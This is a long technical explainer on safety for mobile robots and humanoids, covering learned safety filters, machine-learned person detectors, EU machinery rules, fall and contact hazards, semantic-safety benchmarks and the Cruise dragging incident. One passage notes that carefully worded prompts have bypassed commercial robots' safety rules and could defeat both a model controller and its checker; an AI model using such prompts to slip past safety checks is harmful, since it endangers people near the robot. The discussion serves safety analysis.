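With an avoidance rate of 82.81%, 275 of 1,600 episodes included a collision, or about one in six. At 20 steps a second, the average episode lasted about 15 seconds, so all of them took less than seven hours in total. That is about 41 collisions an hour, while performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours.

This comparison is misleading because the two figures measure different things. Every SafeLIBERO episode has an obstacle in the way, and without a filter the arm collides in about four out of five episodes. If a real arm met such a scene once a day, it would collide about once every six days with the same filter running. Many of these collisions are also slight. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, the median collision moved the obstacle 3.3 cm with the filter and 14.8 cm without it.

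Performance levels are based on the hourly rate of faults that disable a safety function. If AEGIS protects the wrong milk carton, no component has failed, so the collision wouldn't count towards that rate. A robot could collide in one of every six episodes even if its filter ran on hardware that meets level d.

Seven hours of simulation couldn't demonstrate such a low failure rate anyway. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a robot would have to run for about three million hours (more than 340 years) without a dangerous failure.

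For now, these filters are useful for protecting objects and keeping the robot working. The method by English and colleagues prevented nearly four out of five collisions. If the network alone would trigger the example robot's interlock 50 times a day, an equally effective filter would reduce that to about 11. But the designer still has to choose the sensors, speed limit and stopping distance as if the filter didn't exist.

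Path-consistent braking comes closest to being reliable enough to protect people, because its proof holds no matter what the network commands. It would still need a safety-rated system to measure where people are.

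## Can the safety function itself rely on machine learning?

Path-consistent braking depends on knowing where people are, but the sensors that safety engineers trust most, such as bumpers and laser scanners, can't distinguish a person from a pallet. A camera with a trained neural network can make that distinction and can often estimate which way the person is heading.

An engineer could let a learned detector trigger a stop when it recognises a person, or withhold a stop when it recognises the obstacle as a pallet. Withholding a stop is much more controversial, because a mistake removes the protection of the other sensors.

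### What learned perception could add

At full speed, the example robot has to start stopping 2.97 m from a person who may walk towards it, but only 1.05 m from a lamp post. Sonar can't distinguish the two, so the interlock has to use the longer distance for both. A detector that reliably recognised lamp posts, walls and parked cars would prevent many of the false stops they cause. It could also prevent stops for pedestrians who are clearly walking away.

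Robot makers want this flexibility. Fort Robotics, for example, sells controllers that combine information from several sources so a humanoid can take what Mint calls "nuanced actions".

A camera may also detect people whom simpler sensors miss, such as someone whose fur coat absorbs sonar pulses or someone lying below the plane of a laser scanner. The detector only needs to be able to trigger stops to provide this benefit.

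### The objection from safety engineers

An article in DGUV Forum (2025), the journal of the German accident insurers' organisation, argues that classical methods can't provide a rigorous safety proof for an AI system. Such systems are deterministic at their core, but tiny changes in conditions can alter their behaviour, so they often seem unpredictable. The article adds that functional safety standards require qualified development tools, a requirement that AI tools don't easily meet.

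Regulators share some of these concerns. The European Union's 2026 amendment of its AI Act lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI. When the European Commission proposed new machinery rules in 2021, Mattiuzzo, Vock and Mössner (2021) asked in *Sichere Maschinen* whether the draft contained complete, clear and verifiable conditions for letting AI influence or carry out a safety function.

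The insurers are more concerned with proof than performance. A network might miss fewer people than a laser scanner and still not satisfy them, because nobody can derive its miss rate from its design. Engineers can measure the rate, but the result only holds for conditions like those they tested. The makers mostly complain about unnecessary stops, and a network could solve that problem without answering the insurers' objection.

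### Why misses come in clusters

When a network misses a person, the failure is systematic rather than a random hardware fault like a broken wire, so the network will usually miss them again if it gets the same image. Running the same network on two computers can detect a faulty computer, but both copies will miss the same person.

Taking more pictures also helps less than one might expect, because a detector that misses a person in one image is much more likely to miss them in the next. A person crouching in front of a dark hedge, for example, is still crouching there half a second later. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1% of images and processes twenty a second. The chance of missing someone ten times in a row would be 0.01¹⁰ if the misses were independent, but it is much higher because they are not.

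Clustered misses also reduce the benefit of using two different detectors. If each detector misses 1% of people and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of encounters. If half of each detector's misses are shared, both miss the person in 0.5% of encounters, which is fifty times as often and only half the miss rate of a single detector.

This can happen even if the detectors have nothing in common. Suppose low sun shines into the cameras in 5% of encounters, and each detector misses one person in five in those encounters and nobody otherwise. Each detector then misses 1% of people overall. Even if their misses in low sun are independent, both miss the person in one low-sun encounter in 25, or 0.2% of all encounters.

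Similar training data makes the networks' failures overlap more. If two networks learned from the same street images, and few of those images show people in wheelchairs or bent over a pram, both will probably be weak at recognising such people. A third network with the same gap wouldn't help.

This table assumes that the example robot encounters ten people a minute:

| Two detectors that each miss 1% | Both miss | How often this happens |
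|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 0.01% | once every 17 hours |
| Misses only in low sun | 0.2% | 1.2 times an hour |
| Half of the misses shared | 0.5% | 3 times an hour |
| All misses shared | 1% | 6 times an hour |

In 10,000 encounters, independent detectors would both miss about one person, while detectors that share half their misses would both miss about 50. A designer who assumes independence without checking could therefore underestimate joint misses by a factor of fifty. A large overlap is fairly easy to find by running both detectors on the same scenes. These figures aren't accident rates, because most of the people missed would walk past unharmed.

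Adding a different kind of sensor usually reduces the overlap in failures. Low sun can interfere with a camera but doesn't affect sonar. The two can still fail together on a winter afternoon, when the sun is low and people wear thick coats that absorb sound.

### Adding stops without cancelling any

The most cautious design lets the network trigger a stop but never cancel one triggered by a simple sensor. However, the robot still stops for lamp posts, and the network causes additional false stops.

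A designer might then shorten the sonar's stopping threshold to 1.05 m and use the network to provide the longer distance for people. This makes the network a safety function for people who are walking, even though it can still only add stops. If it fails to detect someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the sonar doesn't trigger until they are 1.05 m away, and the robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s when they collide.

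With the longer sonar distance in place, a network can still reduce the number of stops, for example by steering the robot to the emptier side of the pavement or slowing it before it reaches a crowd. The interlock doesn't depend on the network doing this correctly.

### Filters that allow for measurement errors

A safety filter can use learned distance measurements more safely if the designer knows how wrong they can be. The simple barrier filter from earlier limits the example robot's speed to *v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5), where *d* is the true distance to a fixed obstacle. If the measured distance *m* can be too long by at most *ε*, the true distance is at least *m* − *ε*. The filter can then enforce

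*v* ≤ *γ*(*m* − *ε* − 0.5)

With *γ* = 1 per second and *ε* = 0.3 m, a measured distance of 1 m allows a speed of 0.2 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. The robot can drive at full speed only when the measured distance is at least 2.3 m, and it has to stop at 0.8 m. If the measurement is too long by the full 0.3 m, the robot stops exactly 0.5 m from the obstacle, as intended.

Errors in direction matter too. If an obstacle is 1 m away and 60° to one side of the robot's path, the original filter allows 1 m/s. If the angle could be wrong by 10°, the filter has to use 50°, which reduces the limit to about 0.78 m/s even if the distance is exact.

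Agarwal and Raghunathan cite barrier filters that allow for bounded errors in this way, but their own filter for robot arms checks each command against the latest estimate of the hazard's position without allowing for error. They therefore treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee, and suggest adding error bounds and the hazard's speed to the calculation.

The difficulty is finding a value of *ε* that holds, and no value helps with a person the network misses completely.

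### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for estimating such a bound without knowing how the network works. For the example robot, an engineer could use it as follows:

1. Record 999 encounters that the network did not see in training, and measure the true distance to the person in each.
2. Calculate how much the network overestimated each distance. An underestimate counts as a negative error, and a missed person as an infinite one.
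3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the bound *ε*.

The bound is the 990th smallest of the 999 old errors. If the network's error in a new encounter is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 1,000 errors, it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the bound, because it can exceed the bound only if it is among the ten largest. If the network missed the person in ten or more of the 999 encounters, the 990th error is infinite and the method gives no usable bound.

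The reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new encounter was equally likely to have occupied any place among the recorded ones. This assumption fails if the recordings come from summer and the robot drives in winter, or if the camera lens later gets scratched. The filter can also break the assumption by making the robot slow down and turn, which changes the camera's images.

Even when the assumption holds, 99% is an average over all encounters. If 5% of encounters happen at night, the error could exceed the bound in 20% of those and never during the day. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for night, but they need enough recordings made at night and have to know in advance which conditions matter.

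At ten encounters a minute, an error rate of 1% still means about six excessive errors an hour. Reducing the rate to one in a million would require at least 999,999 recorded encounters. With that many, the bound would be the largest error among them, and there would be no bound if the network had missed one of those people.

### Sensors mounted in the building

Ceiling cameras in a warehouse can see a person hidden from the robot behind a shelf, and low sun that blinds the robot's camera may not affect one pointing down. A fixed camera also views the same floor every day, so recordings from that site are more likely to resemble what it sees later. Nvidia's forklift system loses much of the benefit of a second viewpoint because it lets the building cameras switch off the forklift's own protection.

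The signal has to reach the robot in time. If the connection drops, the robot has to stop or slow down and rely on its own sensors. Nobody is likely to install and maintain enough cameras along a delivery route, so the robot could use this approach only at its depot.

### International standards

Functional safety standards long offered little help with learned detectors. ISO/IEC (2024) published the technical report TR 5469 in January 2024 to describe the risks and available methods. It covers three uses of AI:

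- inside a safety function, such as a network that triggers a stop
- in equipment protected by conventional safety functions, such as a learned controller behind an interlock
- in designing and developing safety functions

A technical report can describe methods but doesn't set requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to set them. Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC registered all three parts in May 2024, and they were still in development in January 2025. According to the British standards organisation BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, gives specific details on machine learning and covers how security threats can affect safety.

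### The European Union's rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from January 2027. Two of the six categories on its strictest list concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

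The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a member state, must independently assess everything on this list. For built-in systems, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) specify that this assessment covers only the learning system. A notified body might therefore approve the example robot's person detector without checking whether the whole robot stops in time.

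The regulation also forbids a learning system from changing its own settings or rules after sale where this could lead to a hazard. If the system's behaviour can evolve, the manufacturer must enable recording of data on its safety decisions and keep the data for a year. Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command, but a network whose camera is blinded by the sun may instead indicate that the pavement is empty. The robot would therefore need a separate check that the camera image is usable.

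The AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk systems to those in the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, avoids this overlap. The main technical requirements for AI in machinery will now go into the Machinery Regulation, through rules that the Commission must adopt and that must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amendment doesn't exempt learned detectors from regulation. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that, without the amendment, could fall under both laws (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). It expects the amendment to spare manufacturers a duplicate assessment in principle, but notes that the actual effect depends on rules the Commission hasn't written yet.

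In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, authorities must presume that a high-risk system meets the corresponding machinery requirements if it complies with those standards. This presumption lasts until equivalent standards exist under the Machinery Regulation.

### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

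Most manufacturers would freeze a person detector after training, so it doesn't learn while the robot is working. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether such a network has it. A German publication distributed by the science news service idw reports that many experts want clarification.

The testing company Intertek (2025) thinks frozen networks are probably covered, arguing that their behaviour evolved during training and that the results appear during operation. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a presentation by an Austrian industry association, argues the opposite, citing recital 55 of the regulation. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, since Intertek sells testing and the association's members would have to pay for it.

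The wording seems to support the association's position. The European Union requires manufacturers to assess hazards that they can foresee at the time of sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. This requirement makes most sense for systems that change after sale. But the purpose of the strict list supports Intertek's position. Grounds for listing a category include missing standards and uncertain risk assessment methods, and both problems also affect frozen networks.

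For a detector sold separately, the answer may make little practical difference at first. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers can declare compliance themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms that they must otherwise use a notified body. Without suitable standards for AI, the manufacturer would need a notified body under either interpretation.

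Whether frozen networks count as self-evolving matters more for a detector that the robot's manufacturer builds in and doesn't sell separately. The second list appears to cover only separate products, and a delivery robot isn't on either list. If frozen networks don't count, the manufacturer could probably assess its own detector.

The European Commission's guide to the regulation may help. IBF Solutions, a company that advises on machinery safety, says it is due in the last quarter of 2026. The guide won't be binding, and when the Commission's expert group discussed an unclear rule on seat belts, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text.

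### Certification so far

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public certificate for a learned person detector as part of a machine's safety function, so there is no performance level to report. Testing companies don't publish every certificate, so an unpublished one may exist. Mint mentions no certificate or performance level for the systems from Nvidia and Fort Robotics. Sonair's ultrasonic sensor is certified, but it only locates objects and doesn't have to recognise them as people.

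Certifying a learned detector would require different tests. Current standards represent a person with a dark cylinder, which works for a laser scanner because the scanner only has to detect that something is there. A network trained to recognise people could correctly ignore the cylinder and fail the test, or learn to recognise cylinders and pass without being any better at detecting a child.

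## When are stopping and turning away no longer enough?

A robot with a perfect person detector and an interlock that never fails can still hurt someone, because an interlock can only stop the motors. Stopping them is little help if the stationary robot blocks a cyclist's path, falls over, keeps squeezing a trapped hand or holds a hot pan over a child.

### Collisions with a stationary robot

A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will hit something whatever it does next. The example robot needs 0.75 m to brake from full speed, so it would be in this state if it were moving at that speed 0.6 m from a wall it couldn't steer around. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) limits the definition to collisions within a set period.

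With fixed obstacles, the robot can avoid all inevitable collision states by always leaving itself room to brake. But a cyclist riding at 5 m/s (18 km/h) is more than three times as fast as the example robot. If the robot had to allow for the cyclist steering anywhere, it would be in an inevitable collision state wherever the cyclist could reach it, even if the robot were standing still.

Researchers therefore often settle for passive safety, which guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before any collision. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) notes that a stronger guarantee is sometimes impossible, but that passive safety relies on the obstacles to avoid the collision.

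*Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) calculates the distance at which a robot must react to an oncoming obstacle as

*d* = *d*ᵣ + *v*ₒ*t* + *b*

where *d*ᵣ is the robot's braking distance, *v*ₒ is the obstacle's top speed, *t* is the robot's braking time and *b* is an added buffer. With the response time included and no buffer, the example robot at full speed has to react when the cyclist is 1.05 + 5 × 1.2 = 7.05 m away. Its sonars reach only 4 m. If it first detects the cyclist at that distance, it is still moving at about 0.84 m/s when they collide.

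The robot could achieve passive safety by driving no faster than 0.79 m/s. It would then stop just before a cyclist looking at a phone rode into it at 5 m/s. Stopping first reduces the collision speed only from 5.8 to 5 m/s. At 5 m/s, a cyclist and bicycle weighing 90 kg together have about 1,100 joules of kinetic energy, twelve times as much as the robot has at full speed.

A stronger guarantee, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to stop early enough for the other party to stop too. If the cyclist takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s², they need about 9.2 m to stop. The robot would have to detect the cyclist 16 m away, and the cyclist would still have to notice the robot.

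When the cyclist approaches from behind, stopping makes the collision worse by raising its speed from 3.5 to 5 m/s, which doubles the energy. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes a guarantee better suited to this case, called passive orientation safety. The robot is responsible only for obstacles within a set range of directions, and everything outside that range has to avoid the robot. A robot with incomplete sensor coverage can therefore keep driving, and it can steer away from an obstacle where passive safety would require a stop. Relying on others to avoid the robot is reasonable on a road, where drivers know they must keep their distance from the vehicle in front, but not when a toddler is walking behind a delivery robot.

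Turning away is not always safer than stopping. Before braking, the robot in the 2016 verification study checks whether it can change lanes, but the study assumes only one moving obstacle. On a pavement, the cyclist may swerve to the same side as the robot, or the free lane may contain a pedestrian.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

In a crowd, a cautious robot may not move at all. Trautman and Krause call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

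Uncertain predictions seem to be the obvious cause. If a person may walk in any direction at 1.6 m/s, after two seconds they could be anywhere in a circle 6.4 m wide. Three or four such circles have about the same total area as a 10 m square, so a few people can leave the planner with no space that is certain to be free.

Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of each person would hardly help. Suppose two friends walk side by side towards the example robot and fill a narrow pavement. A perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot contains no gap, so the planner still finds no path. But the friends would probably move apart as the robot approached, and the planner freezes because it leaves out this reaction. Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path typically exists.

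The proposed remedy is to predict the robot's and the people's movements together. The software starts with a separate forecast for each person, then reduces the probability of any combination in which two paths come too close. Suppose a pedestrian has an 80% chance of walking straight on and a 20% chance of stepping aside. If the robot drives forwards, walking straight on would lead to a collision, so the software multiplies that option's probability by, say, 0.01. This leaves 0.008 for walking straight on and 0.2 for stepping aside, which rescales to a 96% chance that the pedestrian steps aside, and the robot continues.

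Trautman tested this approach in 488 runs among real crowds in a university dining hall. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version, and a planner based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above about 0.55 people per square metre. A later version ran in nearly real time on a laptop and came close to human safety and efficiency on recordings of a real crowd. This result is weaker evidence, because people in a recording can't react to a robot.

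The 96% in the example depends on the assumption that people avoid collisions. For a pedestrian who hasn't noticed the robot, the original 80% chance of walking straight on would be more accurate. Cooperative prediction is therefore useful for choosing a route, but a safety function can't rely on it. The 2023 paper on dense crowds combines predictions of pedestrians' reactions with a passive safety guarantee for those who behave differently.

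This combination keeps the planner from freezing, but the safety guarantee can still slow the robot almost to a halt. If people are scattered at random with one person per two square metres, the nearest person is about 0.7 m away on average. By the separation formula, without margins, the example robot could then drive at only about 0.28 m/s (1 km/h), and it would have to stop whenever somebody came within 32 cm. Its bumper can work at that speed, and people may make room for a robot that edges forwards.

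### Robots that fall when they lose power

The example robot is safe on level ground once its motors are off, but a two-legged robot can fall on somebody. Mint describes a humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics that weighs 80 kg, the same as the example robot. If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 630 joules, seven times the example robot's kinetic energy at full speed. A robot 1.7 m tall that topples like a rigid pole can hit anybody within 1.7 m, and its head reaches about 7 m/s just before it lands.

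Brandt considers a falling robot a physical hazard to people if it weighs more than 30 kg. He works for a company that sells robot arms, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but the physics supports him.

A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, can therefore cause the injury it is meant to prevent. A category 1 stop gives the robot time to kneel or sit down first, but this requires working knees, sensors, software and electricity. If people's safety depends on the robot getting down, that movement needs a performance level of its own.

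An emergency stop button that simply cuts the power also becomes harder to justify, because the person who presses it may be standing where the robot will fall. The European exception for emergency stops that wouldn't lessen the risk might then apply, but a button that makes the robot sit down is probably a better solution.

Manufacturers have several ways to reduce the danger:

- Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal, in the article carried by Mint, that the company's robot tries to regain its balance after a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a demolished building. Lowering the centre of mass by 0.4 m before toppling would halve the energy of the remaining fall, and the robot would land on a smaller area.
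- Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. This leaves it with less far to fall before the person arrives. If kneeling took one second and the response 0.2 s, a person would walk 1.9 m in the meantime. A robot 1.7 m tall would have to detect them at least 3.6 m away, which is often impossible at a corner.
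- Dexmate, an American company, puts its robots' long arms on a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics. The low centre of mass makes the robot stable without power, but it can't climb stairs.

ISO is still drafting the international standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include robots with two or four legs and balancing robots on wheels. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the committee defined the category by stability because the industry couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

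Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls. A second part, on integrating the covered robots into a particular application, will follow. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

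Most of the humanoid accidents that made the news in 2026 happened in front of an audience. Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo* (2026) describes several in China. In March, a Unitree robot swung its arms, spun and hit a young boy in the face at a show in Shaanxi Province. In May, a dancing robot in Shenzhen stumbled over a step, recovered, then fell in the same place. Another fell during a martial arts display in Xinjiang as children ran onto the field. In October, Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg when it failed to land a side flip.

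In September, a humanoid in China kicked at the engineer who was operating it. According to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*, the second kick knocked the remote control out of his hands, and he had to retrieve it to regain control. Nobody was hurt, and the cause is unknown. If the remote control was also the only way to stop the robot, the engineer could not have stopped it until he got the remote back.

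In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which then moved towards him, swinging its arms and legs. Viewers described this as retaliation. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* suggests instead that the robot was stepping and swinging its limbs to regain its balance. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) adds that somebody may have been controlling it remotely. Cutting the motors after the push could have made the robot fall, while leaving them on allowed the dangerous movements to continue.

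These reports can't show how often humanoids hurt people, since the media mostly cover incidents that somebody filmed. Manufacturers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no serious injuries. None of the reports attributes the accident to a loss of power, the hazard that worries safety experts most. In several cases, the danger came from limbs that were still moving. The new standard wouldn't have applied to these robots, because they were performing in public or working in a shop.

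### When the robot has to touch something

A bumper treats every contact as a fault. But a robot that wipes a table, hands over a cup or helps somebody stand up has to make contact, so it needs limits on how hard it may press.

Force limits protect against bruising and crushing, and pressure limits protect against injuries where the force acts on a small area. A force of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 2 N/cm² when spread over a padded surface of 50 cm², but 200 N/cm² when applied through the 0.5 cm² tip of a screwdriver. The robot's joint torque sensors would measure the same force in both cases. If a learned controller can pick up any tool, its force limit has to suit the sharpest one within reach, or the system has to identify the tool reliably.

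ISO/TS 15066 also distinguishes a brief impact from a lasting squeeze, and for most parts of the body an impact may reach twice the force. The calculation treats skin and muscle as a spring with stiffness *k*. If all the energy of the impact goes into compressing the spring, the highest permitted speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

where *F* is the force limit and *μ* combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a hand of 0.6 kg, and the hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If the hand can move away freely, *μ* is 0.52 kg, and a limit of 280 newtons allows about 1.4 m/s. If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move away, so *μ* is the arm's full 4 kg. With the limit of 140 newtons for a squeeze, the arm can move at only 0.26 m/s.

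Stopping also isn't enough when a robot arm has trapped someone's hand. If the brakes lock while the arm is pressing on the hand, the pressure continues until somebody releases the arm. It is better for the arm to back away a few centimetres or let the person push it aside.

For intended contact, engineers can make the arm behave like a soft spring. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the arm presses on a table with 20 newtons when its target position is 4 cm below the surface. If a learned controller mistakenly sets the target 30 cm below, the force rises to 150 newtons. A separate limit could keep the target within 8 cm of the arm's measured position, which caps the force at 40 newtons whatever the learned controller commands. This limit is as simple as a speed limit, but to set it the designer has to know how much force the task needs.

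Stopping or turning away is difficult for a care robot because its work requires contact with people. A robot that helps a 70 kg person out of a chair by supporting half their weight has to exert more than 340 newtons, far above a limit meant to prevent a hand injury. If it lets go, the person falls, and if it freezes, they are stuck halfway up. Feeding someone requires contact near the face, where OSHA's workplace guidance permits none. ISO (2025) excludes the handling, lifting and transport of people from its industrial robot standard, so a designer can't simply apply the factory limits to a care robot.

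Some companies limit the robot's strength. Brad Porter, who founded the robot company Cobot, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and lack a crushing grip. Weak motors limit a robot's force even when its software fails, but they also prevent it from doing work that requires strength, such as lifting a patient.

### Hazards that no distance describes

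Suppose a robot arm carries a pan of hot oil 1.3 m above the floor, and a child 1 m tall walks underneath. The gap is 30 cm, so a safety filter with a 20 cm margin does not intervene. If an interlock stops the arm because the child is near, the pan may end up directly above the child's head. The safe response is to move the pan away smoothly, or not to carry it there in the first place.

This is a problem of semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and what might happen to them. *LEASH* (2026) notes that constraint-based filters handle only hazards that someone can specify in advance. Nakamura and colleagues went beyond distances by training a filter to keep a bag of sweets from spilling, but it needed labelled examples of that particular failure.

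Foundation models, large networks trained on very varied data, may recognise many such hazards without specific examples. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests this ability, together with "constitutions", lists of safety rules in ordinary language. The researchers had models generate rules from examples of undesirable situations, then amend them to agree better with the judgments in the benchmark about what is acceptable. A rule such as "never hold hot liquid over a person" protects the child only if the model recognises that the oil is hot and that a child is underneath.

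Google DeepMind's second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, uses text, images and generated videos. According to *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026), it draws on reports from an American injury surveillance system and on operating limits from ISO standards. In one type of question, the model is given a description of a scene and must identify the most likely injury. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports that the tested models still had trouble with a particular robot's physical limits, and that smaller models and those with less computing time typically performed worse.

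If the model takes two seconds to assess a scene and the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the pan travels a metre before the assessment is finished. The model can check a plan before the arm starts, but the child may walk in afterwards.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered system in which a model assesses the consequences of an action before the robot carries it out, while lower-level systems handle physical protection such as collision avoidance. *LEASH* instead adds "safety gates" and a shared safety policy to robots driven by foundation models. It also introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 real-robot tasks covering five categories of risk, and uses it to evaluate six foundation models and two robot programming interfaces. Testing a model's actions is more informative than asking it multiple-choice questions, because a model may identify a burn hazard in a description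 and still plan to move the hot object over a child.

Another design would have the model identify the hazard and a conventional filter enforce the safe distance. The model could mark the pan as "keep at least 1 m to the side of people", and a barrier function could check that distance twenty times a second, including for people who arrive later. AEGIS divides the work similarly and has the same weakness, because the proof covers the distance but not whether the model has marked every dangerous object.

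These models also have weaknesses that a bumper doesn't. The first ASIMOV paper cites attacks in which people used carefully worded prompts to bypass the safety rules of commercial robots. If the same kind of model controls the robot and checks its plans, one such prompt might defeat both the controller and the checker.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* claims that closing the remaining gaps will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. This seems too optimistic. A perfect score on 1,000 scenarios would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. A robot with that error rate that made ten safety decisions an hour would still make a mistake about every 33 hours. A benchmark score also gives no evidence about hardware faults or the design process.

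### The wrong response after a collision

Stopping also has to last long enough. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco, then moved off again with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. A human driver in the next lane had hit the woman first and thrown her in front of Cruise's car:

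| Time from the car's impact | Car's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | 7.9 m/s | the other car hits the woman at about 9.7 m/s |
| −0.78 s | 8.2 m/s | she lands in the driverless car's lane, 6.55 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | 8.5 m/s | the software starts to brake and steer |
| 0 s | 8.3 m/s | the car hits her |
| +1.78 s | 0 | the car stops |
| +1.83 s | – | the car starts moving again to pull over |
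| +3.8 s | – | traction control intervenes because her body is resisting the movement |
| +5.8 s | – | the software detects a mismatch between the wheels and starts to stop the car |
| +8.8 s | 0 | the car comes to its final stop |

During the second movement, the car reached 3.4 m/s and dragged her about 6 m. Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. To avoid it, the software would have had to start braking by the time she landed in the lane. An attentive human driver would probably have hit her too, but a human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

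The software's response depended on where the collision had occurred. After a frontal impact with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore classified the collision as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a place to stop.

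Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. The car would have stopped two seconds earlier if the traction control event had triggered the stop. Exponent found no hardware fault that could have contributed, so more reliable components alone wouldn't have prevented the dragging.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as affecting all 950 of Cruise's driverless systems. It could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise changed the collision software and said the car would have remained stationary with the update.

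Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in traffic may cause another collision. But moving off may crush somebody under the car, which is a far worse mistake than blocking a lane. The software should therefore move the car only when it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath, not merely because it detects nobody in front.

The same applies to the example robot. To accelerate its 80 kg at 1.5 m/s², its motors must produce 120 newtons. Friction on a typical pavement would hold back a fallen 11 kg toddler with roughly 65 newtons, so the robot could push the child along. The manual reset after a bumper contact prevents this if the person pressing the button also looks underneath the robot, and it doesn't require the robot to classify the collision.

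### When a simple reactive design is enough

A bumper, a few distance sensors and a stop rule are enough if a robot meets all five conditions in this checklist. The example robot, fitted with a drop sensor, comes close in an office corridor but not on a pavement:

| Condition | Office corridor at 0.3 m/s | Pavement at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| The stopping distance is within reliable sensing range | yes, for people standing still: the robot stops within the bumper's 5 cm of travel | no: runners and cyclists are too fast, and the sonars leave gaps |
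| An impact has little energy | yes: about 4 joules | no: 90 joules |
| Standing still is safe | usually, but not in front of an emergency exit | not on a road crossing or in a cycle lane |
| The sensors can detect every relevant hazard as an object or an edge | mostly: walls, furniture, legs and stairs | no: for example, a coat may absorb the sonar pulse |
| The task requires no contact with people or forceful contact with objects | yes | yes |

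Driving more slowly improves the answers in the first two rows, often with little downside. It doesn't help a robot that falls over without power, and it helps only a little with one that carries hot oil. The answers also depend on the load and the place, so the corridor robot needs a new assessment if someone puts a coffee urn on its lid or sends it into the car park.

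## How is such a robot validated?

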